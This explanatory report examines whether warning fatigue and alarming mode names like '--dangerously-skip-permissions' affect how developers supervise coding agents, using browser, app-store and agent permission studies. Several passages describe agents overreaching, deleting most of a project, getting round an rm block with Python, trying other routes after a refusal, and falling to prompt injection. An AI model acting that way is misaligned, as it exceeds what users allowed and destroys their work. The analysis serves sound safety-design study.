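Habituation is hard to observe, because someone who clicks past a warning may have stopped noticing it, or may have read it and decided the risk was small. Researchers therefore also measure attention more directly. They scan people's brains to see whether the visual areas respond less to a repeated image, count how often people's eyes rest on it, or track how fast people move the mouse to dismiss it.

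Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans and mouse tracking in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*. Their summary, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, reports a "dramatic drop" in the brain's visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. A "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time, held people's attention much better.

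Some of the same researchers then followed people for longer. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated the severity of the 160 that were security warnings. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others appeared with an added symbol, on a red background, or with one of two animations.

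Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. It fell for both varied and fixed warnings, but more slowly for the varied ones.

### Three weeks of the same warning

Nobody normally sees 160 security warnings a day, and the scans couldn't show whether people who look less also behave less safely. Vance and colleagues therefore set up an Android app store and had students download and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording from the microphone at any time. The students had passed a quiz on those four permissions.

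The results cover the 102 students who stayed for about half the experiment or longer. On average, they saw just under five warnings a day, roughly a third of which listed a risky permission. At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, and students whose warning kept changing appearance refused 76%.

The "fixed" warning looked the same for every app, but the list of permissions that the students had to read changed. A coding agent's permission prompts share this weakness, because the box looks the same whether the command inside it runs the tests or deletes a folder.

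Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues point out that this was true for both groups, yet the group with the varied warning stayed more careful. Believing the warnings were false alarms therefore can't explain the difference between the groups, but it could explain some of the decline in each.

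False alarms may matter even more for a word like "dangerously." A developer who has used the mode for six months without losing a file has some reason to think the word is an exaggeration. Even if she reads it attentively at every launch, she may believe it a little less each time.

### When routine messages wear out a new warning

People can also tune out a new warning if it resembles messages they routinely dismiss. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, asked 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, participants had to dismiss a small notice reporting their score before they could continue. A security warning replaced one of these notices. Half the participants got the warning after their first picture, before they had seen any notices, and half after their fifteenth.

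People who had already dismissed 14 score notices were more likely to click through a warning that looked like the notice. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that the likelihood rose from about 25% to 46% for a request to share the user's location. For a request to install a browser extension, it rose from about 25% to 39%, but the evidence for this rise is weaker. The researchers found no significant change for two other security messages that looked quite different from the notice.

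To check whether people were just getting tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People dismissed the duck no faster after 15 pictures than after one, so tiredness doesn't seem to be the cause. The researchers acknowledge that people may still have learned where to click.

A follow-up with the same short title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another brain-scanning study. It concludes that this carry-over may happen even when people can consciously tell a warning from a routine notice. The carry-over was weaker when warnings looked different from routine notices or required a different action.

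### What happened with browser warnings

The largest studies of repeated warnings come from web browsers. Early laboratory experiments suggested that people ignore almost all browser warnings. To check this against real use, Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what people did after more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013. The table shows how often people continued to the website.

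| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The connection to the site may not be secure | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of these warnings, with the big exception of Chrome's connection warning. Chrome showed it on every visit to a site, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust the site. Akhawe and Felt suggest that this difference may partly explain the result, because Chrome users saw more warnings and may have paid less attention to each one.

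But saved decisions also distort the comparison. Suppose a user leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. Firefox saves the decision to proceed and Chrome asks each time, so the user clicks through 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome despite behaving the same way in both. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their connections failed, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this blocking could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

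Technical skill didn't seem to make people more cautious. Among Firefox users, those on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through 34.8% of the warnings about fake sites, compared with 8.9% on Windows, even though Linux gives no extra protection against such sites. Chrome's warning about harmful software showed the opposite pattern, so the evidence is mixed. Still, it gives no reason to expect programmers to keep heeding a warning that others learn to ignore.

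Google later redesigned the Chrome connection warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tested the new wording and layout on people who used early versions of the browser. The wording was short and free of jargon, and the layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced."

| Wording | Layout | Share of warnings people heeded |
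|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The wording made almost no difference to behavior. The yellow background, which the designers had considered because yellow signals a hazard, did worse than plain gray. People didn't understand the threat much better either. In a separate survey, 49.2% of those who saw the new wording correctly identified the threat, compared with 37.7% of those who saw the old Chrome wording. The survey question had two possible answers, so guessing would have produced about the same result as the new wording.

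The improvement in behavior lasted. After Google released the new warning to everyone, people heeded it 62% of the time at first and 61% several months later. But most Chrome users saw it once a month or less, whereas the students in the app store experiment saw theirs several times a day. A good warning can evidently keep its effect for months if people rarely see it.

Better design didn't solve the problem of people not understanding warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people just after they saw real warnings, and still described both adherence and comprehension as needing improvement.

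A flag has no layout, so its designer can't put the safe choice on a blue button or hide the risky one behind a link. The designer can change only the wording, and wording hardly affected what Chrome users did.

### Programmers who approve an agent's commands

Anthropic ran the best-known test of repeated prompts in a coding agent while it was promoting an alternative to them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

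Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Those who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Anthropic's reviewed mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

Habituation would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers also had less to lose than they would on their own projects, which may have made them careless from the start.

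Repetition within the session can't be the main reason so many people approved the dangerous command, because about 83% approved it even early on. Some may have brought habits from months of using other agents, and others may not have recognized the danger or may never have read the prompts. Anthropic's results don't separate these explanations.

Some support comes from people with no stake in Anthropic's product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection but agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real." In an experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent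 overreached.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex. That doesn't follow from the number alone, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful reader would approve too. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans don't look like ordinary prompts, so the higher rejection rate fits the research on carry-over, but they also give users more to disagree with.

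Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that the reviewed mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review carefully. How much this matters depends on how many people stay careful.

In mid-2026, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers who used coding agents, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking similar.

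The decline isn't uniform. In the same survey, 76.6% said they check requests more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The groups were different, but people are also poor judges of their own attention. Salerno and colleagues suspect even the 33.6% is an underestimate.

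Another interviewee sometimes skips the prompts and goes straight to bypassing permissions. Seeing the same prompt too often can therefore lead someone to the unsupervised mode, where the mode's name may be the only warning left.

### How often a user sees the name

None of these experiments tested a mode's name, and a flag, unlike a prompt, doesn't interrupt the user or require a decision. The studies still suggest what to expect, because how a user turns on the mode determines how often its name appears.

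| How the user turns on Claude Code's unsupervised mode | When the user sees "dangerously" |
|---|---|
| Types the long flag | At every launch |
| Recalls the command from the terminal's history | At every launch, but without typing it |
| Uses a private alias | Once, when defining the alias |
| Uses an alias that a colleague set up | Possibly never |
| Makes `bypassPermissions` the default mode | Never, unless the instructions mention the flag |

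The long flag repeats its warning most often. In the app store experiment, each student saw about 71 warnings in three weeks. A developer who types the flag five times every weekday would see it 75 times in the same period. The flag is also more monotonous than the students' fixed warning, whose list of permissions changed.

Typing the warning might slow the decline in attention, since people notice a warning more when they have to interact with it. But a practiced typist doesn't think about each letter, and nobody appears to have tested whether people keep noticing a typed warning for longer than a displayed one. If attention recovers overnight, as it did in the brain scans, users are most likely to notice the word at the first launch of the day.

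An alias such as `clauded` removes the warning, which is different from getting used to it. A developer who types the long flag after a month's vacation may notice "dangerously" again, but one who types the alias doesn't see the word at all, even if the alias is purely practical and not a joke.

Saved answers remove prompts in a similar way. According to Anthropic, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written their own allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command through. Someone who wrote such a rule to stop harmless prompts would also stop the rare prompt worth reading.

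Claude Code's one-time warning, unlike the name, should reach people who use an alias, because the mode triggers it rather than the spelling of the flag. Users can't grow used to a warning that appears only once, but they can forget it, and their saved answer can remain in effect after their circumstances change.

Firefox's saved exception covered only one website with one certificate, the file that the site uses to prove its identity, so a different site or a new certificate could bring the warning back. Claude Code's saved acceptance is broader and can carry over from a container to a laptop. Akhawe and Felt also found that a fifth of the people who clicked through Firefox's connection warning turned off an option that was on by default, so at least those people were making a choice.

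Anthropic could save the acceptance separately for each machine or project. The warning would then return when the risk had changed, which for most people would be rare enough that they would still notice it. The carry-over experiments suggest that the warning should also look different from an ordinary permission prompt and require a different action, such as typing the name of the folder the agent will work in.

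### Does a constant indicator wear out too?

Claude Code's status bar shows the words "bypass permissions on" while the agent works, even to people who turned the mode on through an alias or a default setting. But the text includes no signal word, such as "danger", and because it is always on screen, it is the most repetitive form of warning.

The closest evidence is from browsers, which have long used a small lock icon to show that a connection is secure. Akhawe and Felt review several laboratory studies of such indicators. In one, an eye tracker recorded 16 people browsing normally, and none of them looked at the lock. In another, 30 people used toolbars that displayed warnings about fake websites, and 20 of them still fell for at least one attack.

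A third study compared warnings that interrupt people with one that doesn't. The attack fooled 90% of people who saw Internet Explorer's non-interrupting warning about a fake site, 45% of those who saw the same browser's interrupting warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

These studies were small and used browsers that are now long out of date. They also don't show that people had become used to the indicators, since many may never have noticed them. For a coding agent, the result would be much the same either way, because a developer who doesn't look at the status bar won't learn from it that the prompts are off.

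The indicator is more useful to someone who is already wondering which mode is on. A developer who comes back from lunch and can't remember which mode she left running can check the status bar. The label only has to be clear and correct for this, even if she has seen it too often to be alarmed by it. Claude Code's menu on a phone or browser is incorrect when it keeps showing the previous mode.

The indicator would have to change to catch the attention of users who don't already have a doubt. For instance, it could turn red when a session starts outside a container and stay gray inside one. Changing it constantly would probably be a mistake, because even the students whose warning kept changing its appearance refused fewer risky apps by the third week.

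## Do alarming names deter people from using the mode?

Nobody can directly measure whether an alarming name deters people from using a mode, because everyone who opens the same product sees the same name, and there is no way to count how many would have used the mode under a calmer one. But vendors and researchers have published figures on how many people let agents run without permission prompts, and on what people do when they keep the prompts but tire of them.

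### What the usage figures count

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the unsupervised mode, even though its flag begins with "dangerously."

A quarter of sessions could come from more or less than a quarter of users, though. Suppose 100 developers use Claude Code. Ten always use the unsupervised mode and each start nine sessions a day, while the other 90 never use it and each start three. That makes 90 unsupervised sessions out of 360, or 25%. If all 100 developers used the mode for one session in four, the share would also be 25%. So that figure can't show whether the name put off 90 developers or none.

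Anthropic didn't report where the sessions ran either. Some probably ran in containers, where Anthropic recommends the mode. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of programmers said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's figure also predates August 14, when the company began making its reviewed mode the default on several plans, so the share may be lower now.

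Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the unsupervised mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Someone who once told Claude Code to stop asking about `npm test` counts the same as someone who runs every session without prompts, so the share who had ever used the mode could be anything up to 62%.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose as they gained experience. In the study's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent. It adds that Claude Code asked about each action by default, so some of the rise may come from users setting it up to suit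 their preferences. The share would also rise if beginners hesitated at the word "dangerously" and later stopped minding it.

Surveys of developers give a more cautious picture. For Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 1,100 developers and other professionals answered questions about agents in late April 2026. One question was whether they let agents complete tasks without intervening, and it didn't mention any product's name for the mode. In the chart that Stack Overflow published, 36% answered "never," 24% "rarely," 19% "sometimes," 15% "often" and 6% "mostly." (The post gives the total for "never" and "rarely" as 63%, but the chart's figures add up to 60%.)

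The answers don't correspond to permission settings. The answer "often," for instance, meant letting agents work alone on complex tasks while monitoring them closely, which a developer can do with permission prompts on or off.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it isn't the share of people who use the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Interactive Claude Code sessions that start in the unsupervised mode | A few heavy users could account for most of the sessions |
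| 62% | Claude Code users who have used the mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Many may have done only the second |
| About 20% | New Claude Code users' sessions in which every action was approved automatically | It counts sessions, and allow rules might have done some of the approving |
| 6% | Survey respondents who mostly let agents work without intervening | It relies on self-reports and doesn't ask about permission settings |

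Vendors that use milder names don't seem to have published the figures needed for a comparison. Cursor publishes detailed statistics on how people work, but not the share who choose "Run Everything." Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that frequent prompts drive Codex users to Full Access, but don't say how many users switch. They do report that most use of Codex's desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text the model processes, now goes through the reviewed mode.

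### Broad allow rules as a substitute

A developer who avoids the alarming flag can still get rid of most of the prompts by saving a broad approval rule. Suppose Claude Code is fixing failing tests with prompts on and asks to run a small script with `node`, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. If she approves it and saves a rule that allows any command beginning with `node`, the agent can then write and run any JavaScript program without asking, including one that deletes files or sends them to another computer.

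A user put off by an alarming name may instead choose "don't ask again" when the agent requests permission. She never types "dangerously," and she may think she has approved something minor. The usual "don't ask again" answer contains no signal word. If many people respond this way, the alarming name moves them from a route with a warning to one without, an effect called displacement.

Rules that allow Python and other general-purpose languages have the same effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that an agent that can't delete a file with the usual command, `rm`, can do it with a line of Python. If a user allows Python but requires approval for every `rm`, the agent can still delete files without her approval.

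These rules are common. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active terminal users had their own allow rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It adds that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules for languages such as Python, which it calls "essentially equivalent in practice."

It isn't clear whether Anthropic's 48% figure refers to all active users or only to those who wrote a rule. If it refers to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Otherwise, about 24% of active users wrote a very broad rule, which is still a large group.

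Public settings files support the lower figure. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 files of Claude Code project permissions from GitHub and counted how many contained each rule.

| What the rule allows without a prompt | Share of files | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Any `find` command | 29.0% | Search for files, and run another command on each one it finds |
| Any `rm` command | 22.2% | Delete files for good |
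| Any `curl` command | 21.3% | Download a program, or upload the user's files |
| Any `git push` command | 19.7% | Publish changes to the code |
| Any Python script | 14.5% | Almost anything the user's account can do |
| Any `node` script | 14.4% | Almost anything the user's account can do |
| Any `bash` command | 2.6% | Run any other command |

At most about 29% of the files have the Python rule or the `node` rule, and that figure assumes no file has both. It therefore seems unlikely that nearly every rule writer has a rule this broad. But a user with several projects has several files, so the share of users with at least one such rule should be higher than the share of files.

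The sample is also unusual because developers normally keep this file out of the code they publish. The people in the sample either overlooked it or saw no harm in sharing it, so they may be less careful than most. Someone who never saved a rule probably has no such file. UpGuard's percentages therefore describe people who save rules and publish them, and would overstate how common the rules are among all users.

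Users can end up with broad rules without deliberately trying to escape the prompts. UpGuard explains that Claude Code itself may offer to save a rule after a user has approved similar actions several times. The rule has to be broad enough to cover the next variation, so Claude Code can propose allowing `curl` with any address or `python` with any script. Only 1.1% of the files, or about 200, contained a rule that forbade anything.

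The pattern also appears in Codex and among experienced users. Trębacz and colleagues studied Codex use at OpenAI, where they work, and found "a sizable minority" who allowed every command beginning with "python." In Codex, such a rule can let the command run both without a prompt and outside the sandbox. One person had saved a rule that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`. With that rule, an agent that still had to ask about other commands could start a second agent with no prompts and no sandbox.

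### How displacement changes the result

This hypothetical example uses invented numbers to compare what a product's 1,000 developers would do under a neutral name and under an alarming one. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that nobody writes broad rules under the neutral name.

| What the developers do | Neutral name | Alarming name |
|---|---|---|
| Use the unsupervised mode | 400 | 250 |
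| Write broad allow rules instead | 0 | 120 |
| Answer the prompts or use a reviewed mode | 600 | 630 |

With the alarming name, 150 fewer developers use the mode, a fall of 37.5%. But 120 of those 150 have instead written rules that let through almost any command, so the number working with few or no effective checks has fallen only from 400 to 370, or by 7.5%. A vendor that counted only use of the flag would overestimate how much the name had helped.

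Whether real users behave like this is unknown. Anthropic, OpenAI and UpGuard show that broad rules are common, but they don't show that people write them because a name frightened them. Many of those people may never have considered the flag, and some may use both. Trębacz and colleagues blame the prompts themselves, and a user interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. People interrupted that often would look for a way to avoid the prompts whatever the flag was called, though its name could still influence which way they choose.

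A broad rule is also slightly less risky than the unsupervised mode. With only a Python rule, Claude Code would still stop to ask before running a plain `rm`, and most agents use the plain command when they have no reason to avoid it. The rule therefore gives some protection against an ordinary mistake, but much less against an attacker, who can write the planted instruction to use Python, or against an agent that looks for another way after the user refuses.

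A broad saved rule is worse than the flag in one respect, because it stays in force in that project for months, while the flag applies only to the session started with it. The status bar also shows "bypass permissions on" while the flag is on, but a session with a broad rule looks like any other session with prompts.

Claude Code's reviewed mode now blocks part of this route. It ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so those commands go to the second model. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again, without any notice, as soon as the user switches to another mode.

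### Does knowing the risk make people careful?

A word like "dangerously" can deter people only if being reminded of a risk changes what they do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found little sign that it does. They asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action, from reading secret files to running destructive commands, without looking closely. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type.

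Of the 147 developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of neither.

Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and for how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The odds were still about 2.8 times as high in the group that knew of incidents. People who approve carelessly might also run into more incidents themselves, so the survey doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. But it gives no support to the idea that people who know the risk will act on it.

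Developers who were more concerned about the risks didn't report using more safeguards. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving more without close review for six of the seven types of action.

A person who carelessly approves individual actions might still be cautious about turning on an unsupervised mode. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time. These people would probably avoid an unsupervised mode whatever it was called, and some heavy users would turn it on regardless. Changing the name can only affect people between these two groups, and nobody has measured how many there are.

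### Why reports of damage don't give a rate

The benefit of a deterrent also depends on how often the mode causes harm. If one in ten unsupervised sessions ended in lost files, even a small deterrent effect would be worthwhile.

Zhong and colleagues gathered the largest collection of cases, 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most were fault reports on GitHub, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 of the 290. Zhong and colleagues say these users turned on "YOLO mode" because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

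The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in the unsupervised mode. This similarity is not good evidence that the mode is no more harmful than any other, because the reports cover 13 products over two years, whereas the 25% describes one product in 2026.

Zhong and colleagues classed only 158 of the 290 as incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 were demonstrated attacks, and 83 were weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. The 80 come from all three groups.

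Public reports can't show how often the mode causes harm, because they give neither the number of unsupervised sessions nor the number that went wrong. They leave out every session that went well and every loss that the user didn't notice or didn't post about. Users who stop a bad deletion at a prompt have no loss to report, which would make automatic approval look more common among the reports than it is among agents' mistakes. Users who lost files after ignoring a warning might be too embarrassed to post, which would make it look less common.

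The reports are more useful for showing what can happen. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, some of the loss was permanent. They also found 31 reports in which a prompt appeared but didn't give the user enough information to judge the command, so keeping the prompts on doesn't guarantee safety. In one case, a Cursor user turned off the protection against deletions so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

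Anthropic has compared harm in manually approved and reviewed sessions, but it gives no figure for unsupervised ones. It does report a prompt injection test that it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attacks ten times each. On average, 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code's unsupervised mode, while 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used their own browser connection, so the exact numbers may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, a gap this wide means a rate of harm measured in one product would be a poor guide to the rate in another, even if both had turned off every approval prompt.

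### Why comparing products doesn't isolate the name

Even if Cursor reported that 40% of its sessions used "Run Everything," compared with Claude Code's 25%, the difference would not by itself show that the word "dangerously" deters people. The products also differ in how often they ask for approval and in what protects the user when they don't ask. The table shows the settings that Zhong and colleagues recorded for three of the products.

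| Product | Does it ask before editing a project file? | Sandbox for shell commands | A name for the unsupervised mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | Off unless the user turns it on | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` |
| Codex | No | On, with an offer to rerun a failed command outside it | `--yolo` |
| Cursor | No | On, with a similar offer | "Run Everything" |

The more often a product prompts for approval, the more reason its users have to turn the prompts off. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions ran inside the sandbox and only the other 720 would have needed the user's approval. With manual approval, Claude Code prompts the user before most edits and commands. If Claude Code users used the unsupervised mode more than Codex users did, the number of prompts might explain the difference, and the alarming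 name could still be deterring some of them.

Developers also differ in how much freedom they give their agents. Wu and colleagues compared this freedom across 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. In their statistical model, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between the kinds of work explained only 2.1%. If one product attracts more developers who like to give agents freedom, its unsupervised mode will be popular whatever the vendor calls it.

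Defaults can also change usage, even when nobody considers a mode's name. In the Cursor forum thread *Run mode not respected*, a user complained about a checkbox labeled "Enable Auto-review" on the command approval card. Cursor had ticked the box in advance, so approving one command could change the setting for all the user's work. Someone conceded in a reply that this didn't make consent clear enough. Auto-review is a reviewed mode, so the user still had some checks, but a count of its users would include some who hadn't meant to choose it.

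Comparing one product's usage before and after a renaming would avoid some of these problems, but vendors haven't published figures for both periods. Without that comparison, high use doesn't rule out that the name deters some people. If Claude Code's flag were called `--no-prompts`, the share of unsupervised sessions might be 40%, or it might still be 25%, or even less if the alarming name attracts some people.

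### A randomized test of two names

A vendor could test whether an alarming name deters people by showing different names to users at random. For example, half of new users might see "Dangerously skip permissions" in the menu and help text, and the other half "Skip permissions." The mode's behavior, menu position and first-time warning would be the same for both groups. Any difference in use larger than chance would explain would be due to the word "dangerously."

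New users are the best choice, because experienced ones already know the old name. The vendor should accept both spellings of the flag from everyone, because otherwise commands copied from guides would fail for half of users. Some users would still see the other group's name in a blog post or on a colleague's screen. Many would also have seen other products' names, since 91.1% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues used at least two agents. This exposure to other names would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

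The vendor also has to assign mode names by developer, not by session. One developer's sessions tend to be alike, so 100 sessions from one developer provide much less information than one session from each of 100 developers.

How many people the test needs depends on how small an effect it should be able to detect. Suppose that 25% of users turn on the mode under the calm name and 22% under the alarming one. The 25% is borrowed from Anthropic's count of sessions, since there is no published share for users. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of finding the three-point fall if it is real (80% power). The standard formula for the number of users in each group is

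n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.25 and 0.22. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power.

- The first part is 2.80², or 7.84.
- The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. It is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.3591.
- The difference between the shares is 0.03, and its square is 0.0009.

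So n is 7.84 × 0.3591 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,100 users per group and 6,300 in all. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a smaller effect takes many more users.

| Share using the mode under the calm name | Under the alarming name | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | About 250 |
| 25% | 20% | About 1,100 |
| 25% | 22% | About 3,100 |
| 25% | 24% | About 29,000 |

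Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts had 1,053 testers. That many people, split into two groups, would be enough to reliably detect a fall of about seven percentage points, but not one of three. Detecting a three-point fall would take 6,300 users, a small number for a vendor with millions. The vendor would need more if it assigned names by team so that colleagues didn't see both. With teams of ten whose members behave slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the requirement rises by 45%, to about 4,500 users per group.

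Counting only the people who turn on the mode would miss displacement. In the invented example, use of the mode fell from 40% to 25%, a drop that a test with about 150 people per group could detect. But the share working with few or no effective checks fell only from 40% to 37%, and detecting that would take about 4,100 people per group. A vendor that ran the smaller test could announce in good faith that the alarming name works, because the test would not show that most of the deterred users had written broad rules.

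The test should therefore also count people who save rules for `python`, `node` or any shell command. The share of each user's commands that ran with no prompt, reviewer or sandbox would be an even better measure, because it would cover every way of running commands unsupervised, including ones the vendor hadn't thought of.

The vendor should also record whether people use the mode in a container, as far as the program can detect one. A count of users alone can't show whether a name deters people from using the mode only on their laptops or in containers too.

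## When does the warning become a badge?

An alarming name could attract some of the people it is supposed to deter. If "dangerously" put off 50 developers and tempted 20 others, the vendor would see only that 30 fewer people used the mode. A warning might tempt people through reactance (wanting to do what they are warned against) or signalling (wanting others to know they do it). These explanations lead to different predictions about who uses an unsupervised mode and whether they talk about it.

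### Defying a warning and showing off

Reactance is the desire to do something because one feels warned against it or forbidden to do it. *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption* (Bushman, 1998) describes it as an unpleasant state that people can relieve by doing what the warning discourages. It should be strongest when the warning comes from an authority, because authorities put more pressure on people to comply. A developer who feels it might use Claude Code's flag on her laptop partly because Anthropic advises against that. She would probably dislike being told what to do in general. She wouldn't need an audience and might never mention the mode to anyone.

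Signalling means using the mode to show that one is skilled or bold. Someone signalling to others will mention the mode in talks and posts, and it should be most popular in groups that admire its use. People can also signal to themselves without an audience, but both kinds of signalling would depend on the mode having a daring name rather than a plain one such as `--no-prompts`.

Using the flag is a poor signal of skill, though. It may show competence in a programmer who risks little because she has a good container and recent backups, but a beginner can type the same command on a laptop full of company passwords.

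Many users may feel neither motive and just want fewer interruptions. If so, they will use the mode more when a product prompts them more often, whatever the mode is called.

### Labels on violent films and cream cheese

In 1996, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published the best-known experiments on warnings that attract people. They gave college students one-paragraph descriptions of invented television films, some with a warning label in capital letters between asterisks. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) gives the sample as 360 students, half of them men, and the number of films as twelve.

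In the first of the three experiments Wren summarizes in *FORBIDDEN FRUIT VS. TAINTED FRUIT*, warning labels made students more interested in violent programs, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesperson on public health. In the second, students also answered a questionnaire on reactance, with questions such as whether they tended to do the opposite of what others told them. Those who scored high were especially interested in violent programs with a warning.

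The third experiment compared warning labels with labels that only inform. "This film contains some violence" is informational, and adding "viewer discretion is advised" makes it a warning because it also tells viewers how to behave. The warnings raised interest more than the informational labels did.

Bushman then tried the same comparison on food, where he could also measure what people chose. He told 360 students that they were helping to evaluate cream cheese and offered them a full-fat, a reduced-fat and a fat-free version. A third of the students saw no labels. Another third saw the percentage of each cheese's calories that came from fat, which was 90% for the full-fat version. The last third saw the same figure plus a warning from the Surgeon General that fatty food increases the risk of heart disease. The students rated how much they wanted to taste each cheese, then picked one to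 eat.

| Label | How much students wanted the full-fat cheese | What they picked |
|---|---|---|
| None | Most | The fattiest cheeses on average |
| Information only | Least | Less fatty cheeses |
| Information and warning | In between | Less fatty cheeses, about the same as with information only |

Bushman's conclusion that the warning made people want full-fat cheese more holds only in comparison with the information label, and that difference was not quite statistically significant. Compared with no label, the warning did not increase the desire for full-fat cheese, and it led people to eat kinds with less fat.

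The students' ratings didn't match their choices, which makes it hard to infer use from enthusiasm. Bushman suggests that warnings can have a considerable influence when people have an easy and reasonably satisfactory alternative, as the students did. Claude Code's reviewed mode now gives its users such an alternative too.

The "skip permissions" part of Anthropic's flag resembles the information label, and "dangerously" adds a judgment but no advice. Anthropic's instruction to use the mode only in isolated environments is closer to the Surgeon General's warning, so it might provoke more reactance than the name does, though nobody appears to have tested this.

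The information label did as well as the warning in this experiment, as Bushman expected, because the students already knew that fatty food is bad for the heart. The result may not apply to calm, descriptive names for coding agent modes. Many newcomers to these agents have never heard of prompt injection, so a plain description of the mode would not remind them of it.

### How often warnings backfire

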